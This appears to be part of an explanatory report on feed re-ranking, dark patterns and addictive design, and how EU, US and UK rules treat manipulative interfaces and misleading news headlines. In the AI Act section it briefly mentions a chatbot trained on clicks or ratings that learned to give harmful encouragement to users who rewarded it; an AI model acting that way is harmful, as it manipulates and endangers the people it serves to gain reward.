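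Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares its own result with one-off measures to make people less hostile to the other party, such as watching an advertisement or taking a quiz. These measures have a larger effect, narrowing the gap in warmth between the parties by 5.4 points on average, but it wears off sooner.

### Effect, cooperation and cost

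| Change | Measured effect | Who must cooperate | Likely loss to the business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting reading time, or surveying readers' beliefs | Effect on harm unknown | Newsroom or testing company | Slower tests and some clicks |
| Rewriting headlines deeply with AI | More trust from the other political side | Newsroom | Unclear: interest held steady in one study, but negative headlines made people readier to pay in another |
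| Demoting or defunding bait | No good independent estimate | Platform | Some engagement |
| Re-ranking feeds | 1.5 to 2.1 points less polarization | Platform, or users who install an extension | Between 22 seconds less and 19 seconds more per user per day |
| Accuracy prompts | About 10% less intention to share false headlines | Platform, or whoever can reach readers | Probably a little sharing |
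| One-off measures against polarization | 5.4 points, then fading | People willing to take part | Almost nothing |

A small effect on every user can add up to more than a large effect on a few. A one-off measure that reaches 10% of a platform's users has an average effect of about 0.54 points across all users, which then fades. Re-ranking everyone's feed by the methods in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would have an average effect of 1.5 points. The one-off measure would have to reach about 28% of users to match that, even briefly.

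The company's losses add up in the same way. Losing 22 seconds a day from one user is trivial, but a platform with 100 million users would lose roughly 617,000 hours of attention every day. Facebook therefore has a financial reason to refuse a change that X might welcome. Newsrooms can check their headlines and survey their readers without a platform's permission, but those that do still compete for space in the feed with publishers that do neither.

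People who want a different feed now may have to choose it themselves. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let users of Bluesky and related apps select or create feeds of this kind. People who choose a calmer feed are probably not those most drawn to an angry one, so its effects may differ from those in an experiment that assigned feeds at random.

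## What do law and press codes forbid?

Most rules against online manipulation cover the screens where companies sell things, and some newer ones cover social media feeds. Very few cover the wording of news headlines. The most direct is in a press code that British newspapers have agreed to follow.

### Dark patterns and addictive design

A dark pattern is an interface designed to push people into choices they would not otherwise make. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the example of a shop falsely claiming that a product has almost sold out. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the EU's consumer protection commissioner, has cited data showing that 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns.

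Addictive design means features such as infinite scroll and autoplay that prolong use beyond what the user intended. *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* treats it as a subset of dark patterns, though it can work without deceiving anyone, unlike a false low-stock warning that misleads a shopper about one purchase. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped.

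Suppose a parent reads the school-water story on a newspaper's site. The site is using a dark pattern if it asks for an email address and labels the refusal button "No, I don't care about my child's health". An unrelated video that starts as soon as the parent reaches the end of the story is the kind of feature regulators call addictive. The headline that brought the parent to the page is normally neither, because it is part of what the newspaper publishes, not the interface around it.

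### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only to AI systems, so it doesn't cover editors who write headlines and compare the clicks themselves. A newsroom is clearly using an AI system if one language model writes its headlines and another predicts which will get the most clicks. A bandit algorithm is harder to classify, because it adapts to readers' clicks but does little more than update a few counts.

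The main ban, in *Article 5*(1)(a), has three elements, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them.

The ban applies only if the system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the European Commission's guidelines give the example of a video with images or text that flash past too quickly for viewers to notice. A catchy headline isn't subliminal, since readers can see every word of it, but a false one could be deceptive.

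The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's final text covers such distortion even if it is unintended, and protects groups as well as individuals.

The decision must cause **significant harm** or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. According to the recital, harm can accumulate over time.

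The third element excludes most headlines. Suppose an AI system writes "City schools are poisoning children with lead" and the headline leads a parent to open the story. The headline is deceptive, and the parent might not have clicked on an accurate one. But the parent has lost perhaps a minute and, after reading the article, knows which three schools failed. A feed that shows an anxious person frightening stories every day for a year is a more plausible case because the harm can build up. An investigator would still have to connect that harm to a forbidden technique.

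The word "purposefully" is also difficult to apply when software learns a manipulative technique that its provider did not intend. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* accepts that this can happen during training. This matters for language models trained on clicks or ratings, such as the chatbot that learned to give harmful encouragement only to the users who rewarded it.

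Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not require a hidden or deceptive technique, but it still requires material distortion and significant harm. A system that found anxious 14-year-olds and timed its messages for their worst moments would come much closer to breaking this rule than a headline shown to everyone. An anxious adult is less clearly protected, unless the anxiety amounts to a disability.

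*EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unofficial guide to the law, warns that people who know the ban only by its shorthand name, "manipulative AI", will wrongly think it covers most of the modern consumer internet. A 2026 amendment did not widen that ban. It added prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*), which apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

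### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms, meaning services that store what their users post and show it to the public. A newspaper's own articles fall outside this definition. The comments under them usually do too, because they are a minor addition to a service under editorial control. The DSA therefore applies to the feed where someone shares the school-water story, but not to the newspaper's homepage.

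Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. It doesn't make a platform responsible for a misleading headline that a user posts, because the user wrote or chose the words. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

Two other articles deal with ranking. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors that determine what they recommend and how users can change them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a user's behaviour and interests.

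A feed without profiling can still rank posts by engagement. Showing everyone the posts with the most replies would satisfy Article 38 but might still promote attacks that people feel they have to answer. Users also have to find and choose the feed without profiling, and most people in the 2023 experiment on X had kept the default feed.

The strongest provisions on feeds are Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These include risks to public debate, elections, public health, children, and physical and mental well-being. A platform can break these rules even if every post on it is legal. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes the first case against TikTok's design as a move beyond illegal content to the platform's own features.

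### Three preliminary findings

In February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, and argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them on "autopilot". TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and promised to challenge them by every means available.

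On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission found Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks that infinite scroll and autoplay pose to users' mental health, including children's. Meta denied similar accusations in an American court case that summer, saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app.

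The second finding against TikTok, on 6 November, comes closest to addressing engagement-based ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this dangerous when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Its examples do not include hostility between political groups or misleading news.

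The Commission argues that TikTok failed to properly assess and reduce the risks of its feed. This is easier to show than harm to a particular person, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made anyone ill. The finding is therefore limited as evidence of harm, since a company can assess a risk badly even if the risk turns out to be small.

All three announcements are preliminary, so none establishes a breach or imposes a fine. The companies can see the evidence, reply to it and propose changes. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. Cecilia Isola, a legal researcher, told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases had lasted another year or more after the Commission's findings.

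### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a much broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions and may change it. As proposed, the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

Article 10 would prohibit any business that deals with consumers from running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate" them or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but that Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only to platforms. It would therefore cover a newspaper's subscription page.

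The proposal would also blacklist ten practices, making them illegal in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) mentions fake notifications, free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of saying no. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. A fake notification saying "Your child's school has failed a safety test" would be much easier to challenge under this list than a headline with the same words.

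Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. It would mainly require that users be able to disable features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

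Article 3(3) may matter more for headlines than either of these. It counts continued use of a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects, so a reader who spends time but no money can still be a consumer making a protected choice. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, describe this provision as a clarification of how people already interpreted existing law.

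For large cross-border cases, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Breaking any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so authorities would not have to prove unfairness separately.

### Does an off switch go far enough?

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the blacklist but argues that the rules on addictive features leave too much work to users. She advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. The Commission considered requiring attention-maximising features to be off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She compares the likely result to cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules. She also worries that companies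 might use the off switch as a defence against other accusations of manipulation.

Evidence on people's choices supports part of her argument. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people who could set time limits did so, but the researchers had helped them. Far fewer people would probably use a switch hidden in a settings menu. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off until users turned them on, although people who answer consultations aren't typical consumers.

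Sibony and colleagues have different objections. They call the act's title a misnomer because the act would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices both online and offline. They support letting the Commission update the blacklist, but think this power should cover all the banned practices, not just the digital ones. Before the act was proposed, the DSA Observatory had asked in its policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a broader ban on design that serves a company's commercial interests at the expense of users' autonomy. That ban would have been closer to the philosophical accounts of manipulation, but companies would have found it harder to know when they were complying.

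Industry critics think the proposal already goes too far. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that people could also use books or television "compulsively" or "excessively". This argument is stronger against the word "addictive" than against the rule, because Allcott and colleagues' definition needs no medical diagnosis. It depends on whether people choosing in advance would prefer not to have the feature. A novel that someone is glad to have stayed up reading would not meet that definition, and neither would many feeds.

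*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The group argues that the act duplicates the DSA and that companies might have to monitor people's behaviour to find out who is vulnerable. For personalised advertising and pricing, though, the proposal does not require companies to collect extra personal data to learn whether someone is protected. The group also warns that a ban on nagging could prohibit useful reminders to turn on security settings.

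### The United States

American law has been applied to social media feeds mainly through injury lawsuits. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, identified as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta has since appealed, and Google said YouTube would too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

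The case tested a way around Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. KGM's lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than the posts she saw. The companies repeatedly objected that the arguments were straying into content. The objection has some merit, since infinite scroll would not hold anyone for long without posts they wanted to see. But two apps can carry the same videos while only one plays the next video automatically, so design is a separate choice that a company makes.

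The verdict could influence thousands of similar cases, but it concerned one person and doesn't show how often these features injure other users. It also doesn't help someone who was only misled by a headline.

In 2024, California and New York passed similar laws that prohibit companies from giving children an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws focus on feeds that use data about the user to recommend posts, and both allow children to see posts from accounts they follow. Even if its headlines are dramatic, a newspaper homepage that shows every visitor the same stories doesn't fit that description.

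NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged the California law on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of the law, but did block a requirement to hide the number of likes from children by default. The companies argue that choosing and ordering posts is a form of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely agreed where platforms apply their own content standards. It expressly did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to what users do, which are close to pure engagement-based ranking.

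The free-speech defence can also conflict with Section 230. If a feed is the platform's own speech, the platform has a weaker claim that it is only carrying other people's words. A federal appeals court accepted that reasoning in a 2024 case against TikTok, but another ruled in 2025 that Section 230 protected Facebook's ranking of posts.

Newspapers have no such conflict. The First Amendment protects a publisher's own headlines, although Section 230 doesn't, because the publisher wrote them. A court would find it very hard to justify ordering a newspaper to use the plain school-water headline instead of the negative one.

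### Why consumer law leaves most headlines alone

EU consumer law covers commercial practices, which traders use to promote, sell or supply products. A newspaper is acting as a trader when it advertises a subscription as free and then charges for it. When it reports on lead in school water, it is also exercising press freedom. The European Court of Human Rights has held that this freedom allows journalists a degree of exaggeration, and even provocation.

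It is not entirely clear whether EU law on unfair commercial practices can apply to headlines. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered a free German newspaper that had published sponsored articles without properly labelling them as advertisements. The court held that the directive on unfair commercial practices could not be used against the publisher, partly because the articles were unlikely to affect people's decision to pick up the paper. A tested headline is different because the test measures whether its wording changes people's decision to open a story. If using a service counts as a transactional decision, a lawyer could argue that a knowingly false headline on a site funded by advertising is a commercial practice.

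Courts have good reason to resist that argument. An authority that could punish misleading emphasis would have to decide which facts each story should emphasise. In the school-water case, city officials could complain that "Toxic lead contaminates water at three city schools" leaves out the 37 schools that passed. A newspaper that feared a fine of several percent of its turnover might hesitate to report on the city at all. This protection also means that misleading headlines usually go unpunished.

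Other laws protect the people headlines are about, which sometimes helps readers indirectly. In 2015 the German magazine *TV Movie* posted photographs of four television presenters on Facebook and said that one of them was retiring because of cancer. Readers had to click to learn which one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that one of the other three, Günther Jauch, was entitled to €20,000, though readers who had clicked out of worry for him received nothing. The magazine lost because it had used his picture to attract clicks to a story that had nothing to do with him.

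Libel law also covers headlines, but courts differ on whether the article can make up for a defamatory one. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), Britain's highest court held that a headline and photographs must be judged together with the article, even though it accepted that some people read only the headline. In 1998, an American appeals court considered a tabloid's front-page headline, "COPS THINK KATO DID IT!", about Kato Kaelin, a witness in the O. J. Simpson murder case. It ruled that a jury could find the headline defamatory even though the article inside made clear that the police did not suspect him of the murders. The American approach fits online reading better, because the great majority of people who see a headline never open the story.

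### Press codes

Most large British newspapers follow the Editors' Code of Practice. Its first clause requires the press to take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information, "including headlines not supported by the text". Publishers must correct significant errors promptly and with due prominence. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) rules on complaints.

The best-known ruling concerns *The Sun*, which ran the front-page headline "Queen Backs Brexit" in March 2016, three months before Britain's referendum on leaving the EU. The article reported anonymous claims that the Queen had criticised the EU in private conversations years earlier. When Buckingham Palace complained, *The Sun* argued that the article supported the headline and that a smaller line on the front page made clear it was reporting a claim. IPSO disagreed, because nobody quoted in the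 article had said that the Queen wanted Britain to vote to leave. The newspaper had to publish the ruling on page two and refer to it on the front page.

IPSO compared the headline with the article, which an editor can do in a couple of minutes before publication. It did not consider whether the headline exploited a bias or what share of readers it had misled. The code therefore works well against false claims but less well against headlines that mislead by omission, since the article may contain every fact that the headline mentions.

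IPSO's reach is also limited. Membership is voluntary, and the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* have not joined. The ruling against *The Sun* came in May 2016, about ten weeks after the headline, and many people who saw the original front page may have missed the later one that mentioned the ruling. American journalists have weaker rules. The Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to take special care not to misrepresent a story when promoting it, but cannot enforce this.

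### Two school-water headlines under each regime

The table compares a false headline with one that is literally true but could make readers think most schools have a problem. Each is assumed to appear in a newspaper above an accurate article.

| Rules | "City schools are poisoning children with lead" | "Lead found in city schools' water" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, in force | Deceptive if an AI system wrote it, but probably legal because significant harm is unlikely | Probably legal for the same reason, and less clearly deceptive |
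| EU Digital Services Act, in force | Does not cover the newspaper; a very large platform may have to consider the risks of spreading it | The same, with a weaker case for action |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, proposed | Probably outside it as editorial content, though it would cover the site's interface | The same |
| US law | Protected unless it defames an identifiable person | Protected |
| UK Editors' Code | A breach, because the article says that 37 of 40 schools passed | Uncertain: the article supports the words, but a complaint could call them misleading |

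The DSA treats platforms differently from the newspaper. If thousands of people shared the false headline, a very large platform might have to consider whether its ranking was spreading a danger to public health. It would not have to remove the headline, because the headline is misleading but not illegal.

Libel law would help the schools only a little. Public authorities can't sue for libel in England, and the First Amendment prevents American governments from doing so. A principal could try to sue, but the headline doesn't name anyone, and "city schools" is a large group.

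Headline testing makes even the press code harder to apply. A newspaper could show a false headline to a quarter of its readers for 20 minutes, then drop it when another version won. Someone who complained the next day would find only the winning headline on the page. Without a screenshot or the newspaper's test records, IPSO would have little to compare with the article.
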